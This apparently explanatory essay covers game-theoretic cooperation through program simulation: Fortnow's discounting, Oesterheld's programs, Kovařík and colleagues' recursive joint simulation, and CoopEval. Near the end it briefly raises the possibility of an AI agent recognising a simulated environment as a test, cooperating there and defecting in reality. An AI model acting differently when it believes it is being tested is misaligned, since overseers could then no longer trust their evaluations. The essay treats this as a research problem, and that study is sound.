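Kovařík and colleagues build on this to show that mixed-strategy simulation sometimes helps both players when pure-strategy simulation does not. They extend the partial-trust game with an option to stay out, which gives both players −200. After the game, Bob has to keep his money in an account protected by one of three passwords. Alice can take the money if she guesses the password, but a wrong guess costs her twice what a correct one earns, so guessing at random isn't worthwhile.

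With pure-strategy simulation and a fee below 0.1, Alice could almost always afford to discover the password, so Bob stays out at least 90 percent of the time. Both players then do much worse than the zero they would each get if simulation were impossible and Alice walked out. With mixed-strategy simulation, the password stays secret and the players can reach the same equilibrium as in the partial-trust game, where Alice averages about 5.8 and Bob about 17.2. A designer who can choose what a simulation reveals might therefore let Alice see how often the program cooperates but not the random numbers behind its passwords.

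### How hard it is to predict whether simulation will help

Outside such classes of games, it can be very hard to tell whether mixed-strategy simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether it adds an equilibrium better than every original one. As with pure-strategy simulation, no known fast method works for every game. The result holds whether "better" is judged by both players' payoffs, either player's payoff, the sum of the payoffs or the lower of the two.

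The proof combines two identical trust games with a third game. Bob chooses at random which trust game to cooperate in, and Alice simulates him to find out. This guarantees an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 − c for her and 1 for him. The third game has an equilibrium that gives each player 1 if a certain puzzle has a solution. The puzzle is to take a network whose points fall into two sets and find k points in each set, with every chosen point in one set linked to every chosen point in the other. If a solution exists, the players could do just as well without simulation. Otherwise, simulation is the only way to get more than zero. Deciding whether simulation helps therefore requires determining whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-hard.

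In a small game, a designer can still work out the answer. Bob could submit infinitely many programs, one for every possible set of odds, but Kovařík and colleagues prove that only a finite number matter. These are the programs at the points where Alice's best response changes. The partial-trust game has three, which cooperate 88.2 percent of the time, 71.4 percent of the time and never. The number that may need checking grows exponentially with the number of actions Bob has. How hard it is to find the equilibria in which Alice simulates remains an open problem.

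## What changes when computation time itself lowers the payoff?

When only simulation lowers the payoff, a program can do any other computation without penalty, even though reading an opponent's code also takes time. In Fortnow's model, every step of computation lowers the payoff. Ann and Ben each submit a program that can read and run the other's, and they play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

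### The price of a step

If a program takes t steps, its player receives δ^t times the payoff in the game's table, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12 for current computers. A billion steps then reduce the payoff by 0.1 percent, a trillion reduce it by 63 percent, and ten trillion leave almost nothing. Fortnow took the idea from economists, who value a dollar next year less than a dollar today. *Discounted Time* (2008), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, presented discounting as an alternative to hard deadlines, such as a one-hour limit that makes an answer worthless if it takes 61 minutes.

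Ann's payoff is discounted only for the steps her own program takes, including any it spends running Ben's. If her program never produces an action, she gets zero. If Ben's program finishes in that case, he gets the best payoff his action could have brought, discounted by his program's running time. Fortnow assumes that no payoff is negative. Discounting would shrink a loss with every step, so a player facing one would gain from a slower program.

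These rules make Tennenholtz's ban on loops unnecessary. If two programs simulate each other forever, both players earn zero. No payoff is lower than zero, so neither player can gain by submitting a program that stalls.

### Comparing first and simulating only a deviator

In Fortnow's equilibrium, both programs follow the same procedure.

1. Compare the other program's text with the agreed text.
2. If it matches, play the agreed action.
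3. If it doesn't match, run the other program to find out its action, then choose the response that leaves the other player worst off.

Suppose the players agree to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and comparing the texts takes a million steps. Each player then gets 3 × (1 − 10^−6), or 2.999997. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program runs it and defects, because defecting hurts him most whatever his program does. He gets 0 if his program cooperates and at most 1 if it defects. By this calculation, the players prefer the agreed program as long as δ^t is above one third, so the comparison could take up to 1.1 trillion steps.

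The slow part of the procedure is the simulation, which runs only after a deviation. Nobody deviates in equilibrium, so only the time spent comparing code lowers the players' payoffs. In the trust game, by contrast, Alice pays her fee in five deals out of six, because simulating the assistant is the only way she can learn what it will do.

Ben could make the punishment hurt Ann too by submitting a very slow program. Ann's program would need at least as many steps to run it, and after a trillion steps she would have lost most of her payoff. If she could still choose, she might well give up. But she has already submitted her program, and Ben knows from its code that it will keep running.

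The punishment can also be harsher than in an ordinary game. Players may choose among programs at random, but the programs are deterministic, so running the opponent's program shows exactly what the opponent will do. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, Ben can secure an average of 1 by randomising. Here he can pick one of three programs at random, but Ann's program runs the one he picked and beats it. An arrangement that gives Ben an average of 0.5 can therefore be an equilibrium, because he would get 0 by leaving it.

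### A coin made of two halves

Some arrangements require the players to coordinate on a random event. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, a couple might want to toss a coin to decide whose favourite event to attend. Deterministic programs can't toss a coin, so Fortnow has each player write a random string into the program before submitting it. The programs ignore these strings when comparing texts, then combine them using exclusive or, which gives a 1 wherever the strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

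The couple can coordinate if each program writes one random binary digit. Both programs choose Ann's favourite event if the digits match and Ben's if they differ. If the payoff is 2 for attending one's own favourite together and 1 for attending the other's, each player averages 1.5, minus a small deduction for the time spent comparing digits. They would average two-thirds if they randomised separately. Ben can't influence the result by choosing his digit, because Ann's will match it half the time either way.

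Longer strings let the programs approximate other probabilities. Ten binary digits give 1,024 equally likely results, so assigning 614 of them to one outcome gives it a chance of about 60 percent.

### What the folk theorem requires

Fortnow's folk theorem applies to every two-player game with finitely many actions and no negative payoffs. It covers any plan, including one that uses a shared coin, that gives each player at least the pure minimax payoff. The pure minimax payoff is the most a player can get when the opponent sees the exact action and responds as harshly as possible. If δ is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to the plan's. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only plans in which the players randomise separately, and its lower limit on payoffs is the ordinary minimax, which is 1 in the rock-paper-scissors example.

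The theorem also requires that each player be able to get more than the pure minimax payoff somewhere in the game. Fortnow shows why with the following example, in which Ann chooses the row and her payoff comes first.

| | Ben plays left | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays up | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Ann plays down | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann and Ben agree to play up and left half the time, and down and right the other half. Ann gets 1 and Ben averages 3. Her program is supposed to compare his code with the agreed text, because he would otherwise play left every time.

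But Ann can get 1, the most she can get, by playing up immediately, whatever Ben does, so Ben's program cannot punish her for it. If comparing takes a thousand steps, she loses a billionth of her payoff and gains nothing, so she skips it. Once her program no longer responds to his code, Ben does better by playing left whenever there is any chance that she plays up. No equilibrium comes close to the agreed payoffs, however small the loss per step.

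When computation lowers the payoff, a player will run even the smallest check only if skipping it would lower the payoff more. Skipping it does so in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other program compares the player's whole text with the agreed one, including the instruction to compare. If Ann submits a program that cooperates immediately, its text doesn't match. Ben's program then runs hers, gets cooperation as the output, and defects. Ann saves a millionth of her payoff by skipping the comparison but loses the rest.

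### Naming the largest integer

The same method works in some games that have no Nash equilibrium. In one of Fortnow's examples, each player names an integer. The player with the larger integer gets 100, and a tie gives each player 50. Any integer loses to a larger one, and randomising doesn't help because a large enough integer beats any random choice almost every time.

Each of Fortnow's programs outputs 1 if its text matches its opponent's. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and outputs a number one higher than the opponent's. A player who deviates gets zero, because either their program never finishes or the other program outputs a higher number. Both players therefore keep the agreed program and get almost 50 each.

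This result depends on the programs reading each other's code as well as on discounting. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) study discounted games in which the programs can't read each other. They let the players' discount rates differ, since each step takes less time on a faster computer. They look for pairs of programs such that, as each step reduces the payoff less and less, neither player gains by switching to another fixed program. In the largest-integer game, every such pair earns both players 0 in the limit, because the players spend so long trying to produce the larger number that the prize is worth nothing by the time they finish.

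### Copying the opponent's behaviour

Matching program texts is fragile, so Oesterheld proposed a program that responds only to the opponent's behaviour. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, called the grounding probability. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's resulting action. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

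When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one copy cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

If runs are free and Ben submits a program that always defects, he gets 4 when Ann's program cooperates without looking and 1 when it looks. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

4 × ε + 1 × (1 − ε) ≤ 3,

so ε can be as high as 2/3. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, states the same limit. At that limit, the program simulates only one time in three. The deterrence condition for a published simulation rate gives the same answer, since an unseen defection gains Ben 1 and being seen costs a defector 3.

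A low ε makes the chain of runs long, because the chain continues at each level with probability 1 − ε. The average number of nested runs is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 0.01 but only 0.5 when ε is 2/3. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that this back-and-forth is wasteful. He suggested that a program could first analyse the code, much as a compiler does, and recognise without running anything that a chain of copying can only end in cooperation. But this works only for opponents whose code the program can analyse.

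Applying Fortnow's discounting to Oesterheld's program shows what the runs cost. (This is an illustration, and it lets programs toss coins, which Fortnow's cannot.) Suppose each run takes τ steps and nothing else takes any time. The chain has exactly k runs with probability ε × (1 − ε)^k, and the player then keeps a share δ^(τk) of the payoff. Adding this up over every possible length gives the average share kept:

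ε + ε(1 − ε)δ^τ + ε(1 − ε)²δ^(2τ) + … = ε / (1 − (1 − ε)δ^τ).

The table uses a run of about ten billion steps, which costs 1 percent of the payoff.

| Grounding probability (ε) | Average nested runs | Share of payoff kept | Payoff from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 50% | 1.51 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 92% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99% | 2.97 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 99.5% | 2.99 |

A chain of exactly 99 runs would leave 37 percent of the payoff. The average in the top row is higher because many chains are much shorter. At this rate of loss, a program that always defects gets less than these payoffs for any ε between about 0.005 and 0.66. Below that range, simulation lowers the players' payoffs so much that they would do better by defecting immediately.

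### Cooperating without checking

Ann can also deviate without defecting, by submitting a program that cooperates immediately and never runs anything. Ben's program still cooperates, either immediately or after running hers and finding that it cooperates. At an ε of one half, Ann gets the full 3 instead of 2.97. She would do equally well with either program if runs didn't lower her payoff, but if they lower it at all, she does better by not checking.

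Ben's program can't punish Ann for no longer checking, because it observes only whether her program cooperates with it, and her program does. But once she has stopped checking, Ben can get 4 by defecting. Ann would then defect too, and both would end up with 1. Each player's checks keep the other from defecting, but neither player has a reason to keep running them, because checking lowers the player's own payoff.

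Fortnow's programs avoid this problem because they punish any difference in the text, but that makes them fragile again. If the players word the program slightly differently, each program treats the other as a deviator and runs it. The programs then simulate each other forever, and both players get zero, which is worse than mutual defection.

In their conversation, Filan suggested combining the approaches, so that a program cooperates immediately if the texts match and otherwise uses Oesterheld's test. Two identical programs would then only have to run the comparison, while differently worded ones could still cooperate. But a program that cooperates unconditionally would still pass the test, and its player would avoid the payoff lost to comparing. With the earlier figures, Ann gains 0.000003 by skipping the check, instead of 0.03. That may be too little to justify writing another program,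 but strictly speaking the combination is still not an equilibrium.

A broader test of behaviour can detect unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld's note discusses PrudentBot, a program from earlier work that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent both cooperates with it and would very probably defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators because they would cooperate with that program too.

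But Oesterheld also proves that PrudentBot cooperates with simpler programs that only check whether their opponent cooperates with them. If time spent searching for proofs lowers the payoff, a player facing PrudentBot would do better with one of these simpler programs. A player facing one of those would do better still by cooperating without any check. More thorough testing catches a player who skips every check, but players still have a reason to skip the most demanding one.

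### Why occasional defection doesn't solve the problem

In the trust game, occasional defection gives Alice a reason to keep simulating, and she still wants to trust an honest assistant. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the best response to a program known to cooperate unconditionally is to defect.

Cooper and colleagues use a trust game to show how safe an unconditional cooperator can be. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player can keep all $6 or return $4. They can reach the fair outcome, $4 for the first player and $2 for the second, if the second submits a program that always returns $4. The first player's program runs the second's twice and sends the $3 only if that program returns $4 both times.

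Two runs are necessary because the real decision is a fresh random draw. If the first player's program checked only once, the second player could be greedy a quarter of the time and average $2.25. With two checks, being greedy at any rate brings less than $2. The second player's program never checks anything, yet the first player has no wish to exploit it, because sending the money to a fair player is better than keeping it. (Cooper and colleagues assume that runs are free. If they cost something, the first player would again be tempted to skip them.)

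Ann and Ben could try to copy the trust game's solution by choosing at random between checking and not checking. If they chose only between Oesterheld's program and an unconditional cooperator, nobody would ever defect and checking would waste time, so they would also have to submit a defector now and then.

Suppose these are the only three programs available, ε is one half and each run lowers the payoff by 1 percent. In equilibrium, each player submits Oesterheld's program two-thirds of the time, the unconditional cooperator 28 percent of the time and the defector 5 percent of the time. All three programs earn an average payoff of about 2.85. Since Oesterheld's program simulates half the time, each player simulates one time in three overall, which is exactly the rate needed to deter defection.

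This solution fails once programs can read code. The players choose their programs at random before submitting them, so an opponent's program can identify the one it faces. Ann could submit a program that defects against the unconditional cooperator and the defector but cooperates with Oesterheld's program. Ignoring the payoff lost to reading, she would average 3.19. In the trust game, Bobble never sees whether Alice is about to trust blindly, so Bobble can't single out the deals she leaves unchecked.

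Oesterheld described to Filan a way to protect unconditional cooperators. Ben chooses at random from an ordered sequence of programs. The lowest always cooperates, and each of the others cooperates only if Ann's program would cooperate with the one just below it. When Ann's program faces the lowest one, it might be in a simulation run by the next one up, which would punish it for defecting. Ann therefore has a reason to submit a program that cooperates even with one that would never retaliate. But this also works only if running simulations doesn't lower Ben's payoff. If it does, and Ann's program always cooperates, Ben does best to submit the lowest program every time.

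A payoff penalty for computation can also support cooperation, if defecting takes more computation than cooperating. Halpern and Pass (2014) show this in *Algorithmic Rationality* for a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In the standard analysis, players defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But a player who plans to defect in the last round needs memory to keep track of the rounds, while tit for tat only has to react to the opponent's last move. If using memory lowers a player's payoff and later payoffs count for less, tit for tat is an equilibrium in a long enough game. With their payoffs, defecting in the last round gains a player 2. If each round counts 10 percent less than the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01 after 50 rounds, so even a small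 penalty for memory outweighs it.

### More than one opponent

With several opponents, a grounding probability may not stop the nested runs from multiplying. Suppose each program in a three-player game cooperates with probability ε without running the others, and otherwise runs both of them. Cooper and colleagues calculate an average of 2(1 − ε) runs at the first level, 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and so on. If ε is one half or less, the average total is infinite. When ε is 0.01, the tenth level alone averages more than 900 runs.

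If ε is below one half, the programs may never finish. Let f be the probability that a program finishes. It does so if it cooperates without looking, or if both of the programs it runs finish, so

f = ε + (1 − ε) × f².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues show that f can't exceed the smaller one. At an ε of 0.4, the program finishes at most two times in three, and at 0.01 only about one time in a hundred. Under Fortnow's rules, its player would get zero whenever it doesn't finish. Raising ε to 0.6 lowers the average to four runs, but the program checks only 40 percent of the time, which may be too little to deter defection.

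Simulating one opponent is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1, while a defector keeps 2 for itself. Each program cooperates without looking with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the others at random and copies it. If Ann sometimes defects, the others copy her either directly or through each other, and each of them defects (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) times as often as she does. Defecting gains her 1, and she loses 1 for each player who copies her. At ε = 1/3, each of the others copies half of her defections, so she breaks even, and the chain of simulations averages two runs. At any lower ε, she loses. This method works because a player can safely punish everyone by defecting. It fails in games where the punisher has to know who defected first.

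For those games, Cooper and colleagues coordinate when the simulations stop. All programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position zero it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, at each earlier position by removing numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it on. Every branch then ends at the same number in the sequence, so the programs finish with probability 1. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a decentralised version of a joint simulation that the players watch together.

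The average running time is still infinite if ε is small, because the same simulations are repeated many times. With three programs at position ten, there are more than a million runs, but only 30 are different. If the program stores each result and reuses it, the average running time becomes finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε. If each run took away 1 percent of the remaining payoff, 30 runs would leave 74 percent of it, while a million would leave almost nothing.

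The players still need a shared random sequence. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player write a random seed into the program and that the programs combine the seeds by exclusive or, as Fortnow's programs do. But a finite seed can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a highest possible position. A program at that position could compute that no other program is simulating it, and defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds this would take too much computation and bring very little gain, but they leave the question open.

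## What can two agents achieve by watching a joint simulation of themselves?

When programs simulate their opponents separately, one simulation may show a defection that another misses. Kovarik and colleagues avoid this with recursive joint simulation, in which all the agents watch the same simulation. Ann and Ben each submit an AI agent to a device that can run copies of both. The agents can be anything from a short script to a language model. Before they play the prisoner's dilemma, the device may show them a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated agents face the same device, so they may watch a simulation first, and so may the agents in that one.

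As before, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

### How the device works

The device follows a short procedure that calls itself.

1. With a small probability, the device refuses to simulate, and the agents see an empty list.
2. Otherwise, it runs this whole procedure on copies of the agents, which produces a list of results.
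3. Both agents read the list and choose their actions at the same time.
4. The device adds these two actions to the end of the list.

Only the last entry on the final list affects the payoffs, because the real agents chose it. The simulated agents, like the real ones, want a high payoff in the real game. They care about their own actions only because the agents above them will see the results.

The device simulates with probability p and refuses with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.99, it simulates exactly twice in about 1 percent of games. Three pairs of agents then act, starting with the pair in the deepest simulation. The table shows such a run for agents that cooperate until they see a defection on the list and defect from then on. In the last column, Ann has submitted an agent that always defects. Her agent's action comes first.

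| Pair of agents | Results seen | Both agents retaliate | Ann's agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest simulation | None | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
| Simulation above it | One | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect |
| Real agents | Two | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect |
| Payoffs | | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Ann's agent exploits Ben's in the deepest simulation but gains nothing, because that game is only simulated. Ben's agent sees the defection and retaliates in the real game.

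### Why a single simulation fails

If the simulated agents don't watch a simulation themselves, mutual defection remains, because an agent that has seen a simulation must be real and nobody will respond to what it does.

When simulations are recursive, an agent that has seen two results may be real or may be in a simulation that another pair is about to watch. Seeing more results would not let it determine which, because the device can always add another level. The agent must therefore weigh what it would gain by defecting if it is real against what it would lose if it is simulated.

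A shared random signal, such as a traffic light, can help a couple choose between two events, but it would not get agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because each would defect whatever the signal showed. In recursive joint simulation, by contrast, one agent's action can change what the other does in the real game.

### Why it amounts to playing forever

Kovarik and colleagues prove that recursive joint simulation is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The proof has two steps.

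The first is to read the list of results as the record of a repeated game. The deepest simulation is the first round, the simulation above it is the second, and the real interaction is the last. In each round, the agents know what happened in the earlier ones but not whether another will follow. The device tosses all its coins before anyone acts, but this is equivalent to tossing one after each round to decide whether to continue, because in either case the agents don't know how many rounds are still to come. The device therefore creates a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p and in which only the last round's payoffs count.

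The second step is to compare this with an infinitely repeated game in which every round adds to the payoffs, but counts p times as much as the one before. Economists call p the discount factor. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, a round that comes after k others has a weight of p^k × (1 − p). This is also the probability that the device runs exactly k simulations, which makes that round the real one. Any pair of agents therefore has the same average payoffs in both games.

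For example, if p is one half, the first round has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. An agent that always defects against a retaliating one gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so its weighted average is 2.5. With the device, it gets 4 in half of all games and 1 in the other half, which also averages 2.5, although no single game gives it that payoff.

The payoffs match for every choice of strategies, so the equilibria match too, and the folk theorem for repeated games applies. For any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff, there is an equilibrium with those payoffs if p is close enough to 1. This holds for any number of players.

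### How often the device has to simulate

The condition for permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma is the same as for Oesterheld's programs, which simulate each other separately. In both cases, a player whose agent always defects gets 4 if the other agent has seen nothing and 1 otherwise, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. The device can therefore refuse at most two times in three, so p must be at least 1/3.

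An agent inside the chain can reach the same answer. Suppose it has seen only cooperation. If it is real, which has probability 1 − p, defecting gains 1. If it is simulated, defecting makes every pair above it defect, so its owner gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. It should therefore cooperate if 1 − p is at most 2 × p, which means p is at least 1/3.

### What an agent should believe about where it is

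The calculation from inside the chain assumes that the agent is real with probability 1 − p. This is a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about one's own place in a world one otherwise understands. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to such beliefs. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put someone to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, and others say one third.

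An agent in the chain never faces the same choice more than once without knowing it, which is the case philosophers disagree about. Several copies of the agent exist in one run, and they cannot tell themselves apart before the device has shown them anything. But by the time an agent has to act, it has seen a list of a certain length, and only one pair in any run sees a list of that length.

Kovarik and colleagues show that under most methods of forming self-locating beliefs, the probability that an agent is n levels below reality is p^n × (1 − p), whatever the agent has seen. If p is 0.99, an agent that has seen 200 results still has only a 1 percent chance of being real. A player in the matching repeated game would assign the same probability to there being exactly n more rounds.

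One method gives a different answer because it gives extra weight to possibilities in which the agent acts fewer times. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two. In the first round, this method puts the probability of a second round at only one third. Now suppose the device simulates half the time. An agent using this method would see an empty list, conclude that it was real with a probability of 72 percent, and defect, since cooperating is worthwhile only if that probability is at most 67 percent. Kovarik and colleagues regard the method as unnatural because it gives such answers even in ordinary repeated games.

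An agent has reason to cooperate here because the other agent may be watching, so the case for cooperating does not depend on a controversial theory of choice either. Some philosophers do rely on such a theory when they argue that an agent should cooperate with a close copy of itself simply because the copy will probably make the same choice.

### What joint simulation adds

With two players and these payoffs, joint and separate simulations require the same amount of simulation. Joint simulation achieves more when punishment requires several players to act together. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates sharing 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If any two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one pirate cannot stop a defector by hiring a lawyer alone.

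When the pirates watch a joint simulation, the two honest ones see the same defection and both hire lawyers. For example, this permanent retaliation deters a defector if 14 × (1 − p) + 9 × p is at most 10, which means p must be at least 4/5.

If each pirate instead runs separate simulations with private random numbers, one pirate can defect three-quarters of the time in a way that each of the others detects with a probability of at most three-quarters. These detections are independent, so both of the others hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The defector averages at least 10.75, which is more than it would get by cooperating. If the others punished by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the defector would still get more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game.

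As Oesterheld described the problem to Filan, everyone has turned against the defector in one punisher's simulation, while everyone is cooperating in the other's. Each punisher then acts on its own simulation, and the actual outcome resembles neither.

A joint simulation also gives each agent a complete history of what both did. Oesterheld's original program receives only its opponent's last action, so, as Filan pointed out, it can't use strategies that also depend on its own last action, such as repeating that action if the opponent cooperated and switching if the opponent defected.

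That strategy is useful because, under permanent retaliation, a single accidental defection ends cooperation. Suppose each agent defects by accident once in a thousand times, and the device refuses 1 percent of the time. The chain is usually long, so in about 17 percent of games the real agents find an accidental defection somewhere on the list and defect. If each agent instead switches its action after the other defects and otherwise repeats its last action, a lone defection leads both agents to defect at the next level and then to cooperate again. Accidents then spoil only about 0.4 percent of games, including those in which a real agent defects by accident. This milder punishment requires more frequent simulation, because a defector loses 2 at only one level. The gain of 1 from defecting must be at most 2 × p, so p must be at least one half.

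### When the number of levels is limited

So far, the probability of another simulation has been the same at every level. Kovarik and colleagues also consider a device whose operator pulls a lever for each new level until they lose patience. The equivalence still holds if the chain is certain to end eventually. Each round's weight is still the probability that it is the real one, but the weights no longer shrink at a constant rate.

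Suppose the operator has money for three levels and pulls the lever with probability 0.8 each time. The table shows how often the real agents see each number of results.

| Results the real agents see | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 12.8% |
| 3 | 51.2% |

An agent that sees three results knows that it is real, so it defects. An agent that sees two results is real only one time in five, but if it is simulated, the agents above it will defect whatever it does, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to an agent that sees one result, and then to one that sees none. The agents therefore defect at every level, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

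Always simulating up to the limit is no better. The real agents would then see three results every time, and the game would be the original prisoner's dilemma preceded by three irrelevant simulations.

Cooperation can unravel even without a fixed limit on the number of levels. Suppose the operator pulls the lever with a probability of 90 percent at each of the first ten levels and 10 percent after that. An agent that has seen ten results is real with a probability of 90 percent, so defecting gains it 0.9 on average. Retaliation can reduce its payoff by at most 3, and only in the other 10 percent of cases, so it defects. Agents that have seen nine results expect this and defect too, as do those that have seen eight, and so on down to agents that have seen none. With permanent retaliation, cooperation can be sustained if the probability of another level never falls below 1/3.

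A budget is less of a problem in games where agents can threaten to switch to a worse equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues note that in some games, players can cooperate even if they know which round is the last. For example, suppose either agent in the prisoner's dilemma can also walk away, which leaves both with nothing. Mutual defection and both walking away are then equilibria, since neither agent can gain by changing its action alone.

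Suppose the device runs one simulation with probability one half and otherwise runs none. The agents cooperate if they see nothing, defect if they see mutual cooperation, and walk away if they see anything else. An agent that defects after seeing nothing gains 1 if it is real but lowers its owner's payoff by 1 if it is simulated, so it has no reason to defect. Each player averages 2, compared with 1 from mutual defection. The real agents still defect after watching mutual cooperation, but walking away after any other outcome makes their payoff depend on what they saw.

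### What the runs would cost

Kovarik and colleagues assume that simulation has no cost and leave a cost per run to future work. The device runs an average of p/(1 − p) simulations, the same number as Oesterheld's programs with the same probability of stopping. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 more than mutual defection, so 2 divided by the average number of runs is the highest cost per run at which a player still does at least as well as under mutual defection. The table illustrates this.

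| Probability of refusal | Average number of runs | Highest cost per run for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 4 |

The last row is the threshold for permanent retaliation. There the agents can tolerate a cost per run almost 200 times as high as in the first row, but they would defect if the device refused even slightly more often.

Two players who split the fee equally can together bear twice the amounts in the table. The fee doesn't affect whether their agents cooperate, because the number of runs depends only on the device's random draws, so an agent can't reduce the fee by defecting. Cooperation can be affected if each run instead shrinks the final payoff, as computation does in Fortnow's model, because a long chain of runs then makes the real game less valuable. If a share s of the payoff survives each run, cooperation requires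 p × s to be at least 1/3.

In the trust game of Kovařík and colleagues, simulating the assistant lowers Alice's payoff, and she keeps doing it only because the assistant sometimes defects. With a joint simulation device, neither player chooses whether to simulate, so neither can skip the check and the agents can cooperate every time.

This works only if the players cannot stop the device. If Ann's agent could veto each simulation, it could veto all of them and so be certain that it was real, not simulated. It could then defect while Ben's agent received an empty list and cooperated. Ann would get 4 and save the fee.

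The players could instead pay an operator in advance, but the operator would then save money by making the device refuse more often than promised. If the device is supposed to refuse 1 percent of the time, raising the rate to 10 percent avoids an average of 90 of the 99 runs. Ann and Ben might not notice in a single game, since short lists also occur by chance. Over many games, they could compare the average list length with the promised average.

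### How retaliation can enforce an unfair deal

An agent can retaliate against any departure from a plan, even if the plan is unfair. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of an agent that demands to defect while its opponent cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. With a 1 percent probability of refusal and the usual payoffs, this would give the extorting agent an average payoff of 3.10 and its opponent 2.69.

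A greedier plan also works. Suppose Ann's agent defects in the first three of every five levels and cooperates in the other two, while Ben's must cooperate in all five. If Ben's agent ever defects, Ann's defects from then on. Under this plan, Ann averages 3.61 and Ben 1.18. Ben would average only about 1 if his agent refused, so he does better to accept.

Kovarik and colleagues expect that joint simulation would usually leave everyone better off in practice. Players have to hand their decisions to agents that the device can run, and they would probably do so only if they expected to gain. So Ben wouldn't have to accept less than the 1 he could get without the device, but he could still end up with 1.18 while Ann gets three times as much.

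He could submit an agent that insists on equal treatment. If Ann submits the greedy one anyway, each agent will see the other break its rules, and both will defect in 99 percent of games. Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems for this reason. Game theorists often welcome these theorems, but they also allow many bad outcomes, and having more equilibria makes it harder for players to settle on the same one. Oesterheld was somewhat reassured that, with shared randomness, the possible agreements form a continuous range, which may make a compromise easier to find than if there were only a few separate points.

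### Where the device could work

The theory assumes that agents cannot tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this assumption can in principle hold for AI agents, because an agent on a computer receives its whole environment as a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same stream. Many simpler agents cannot tell the difference, even if some future conscious AI always could.

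In practice, the difficulty of keeping an agent from detecting whether it is simulated depends on how much it has to interact with the world. In one example, two donors each want to give to a charity if the other does. They authorise a trusted third party to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each donor submits a program that reads a list of numbers, the donations in the nested simulations, and outputs a number of its own. The third party runs the recursive procedure and donates the amounts that the real programs choose. Unless the computer has a security flaw, the programs receive only the list, so they cannot detect whether they are real.

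Suppose each donor in this example values every dollar the charity receives at 60 cents. If both give $100,000, each is $20,000 better off. A donor who gives nothing while the other gives is $60,000 better off. If neither gives, neither gains. Permanent retaliation works if $60,000 × (1 − p) is at most $20,000, where p is the probability that the device simulates. This means p must be at least 2/3, which is an average of at least two simulations per game.

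If the agents instead had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing copy of the banks' systems. An agent that recognised the copy as a test could cooperate there and defect in reality. Kovarik and colleagues take this problem seriously and leave open which agents and tasks can be simulated well enough.

They also don't show that real AI agents would play as game theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games that tempt players to defect, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models consistently defected when they played once. Repeating a game gives players a reason to cooperate if they don't know which round is the last, but the models cooperated much less when their partners varied. Contracts, and mediators to whom players can delegate their choice, were the most effective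 ways to get the models to cooperate. *CoopEval* did not test joint simulation. The equivalence theorem suggests that it would work about as well as repetition for an agent that treats simulated results like a record of past rounds, but a language model might not treat them alike.

Finally, someone has to run the device. Ann and Ben don't need to show each other their code, but a third party who runs the device can see all of it and has to be trustworthy. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might let the players run the simulation together without a third party, with nobody learning anything if one of them departs from the procedure.

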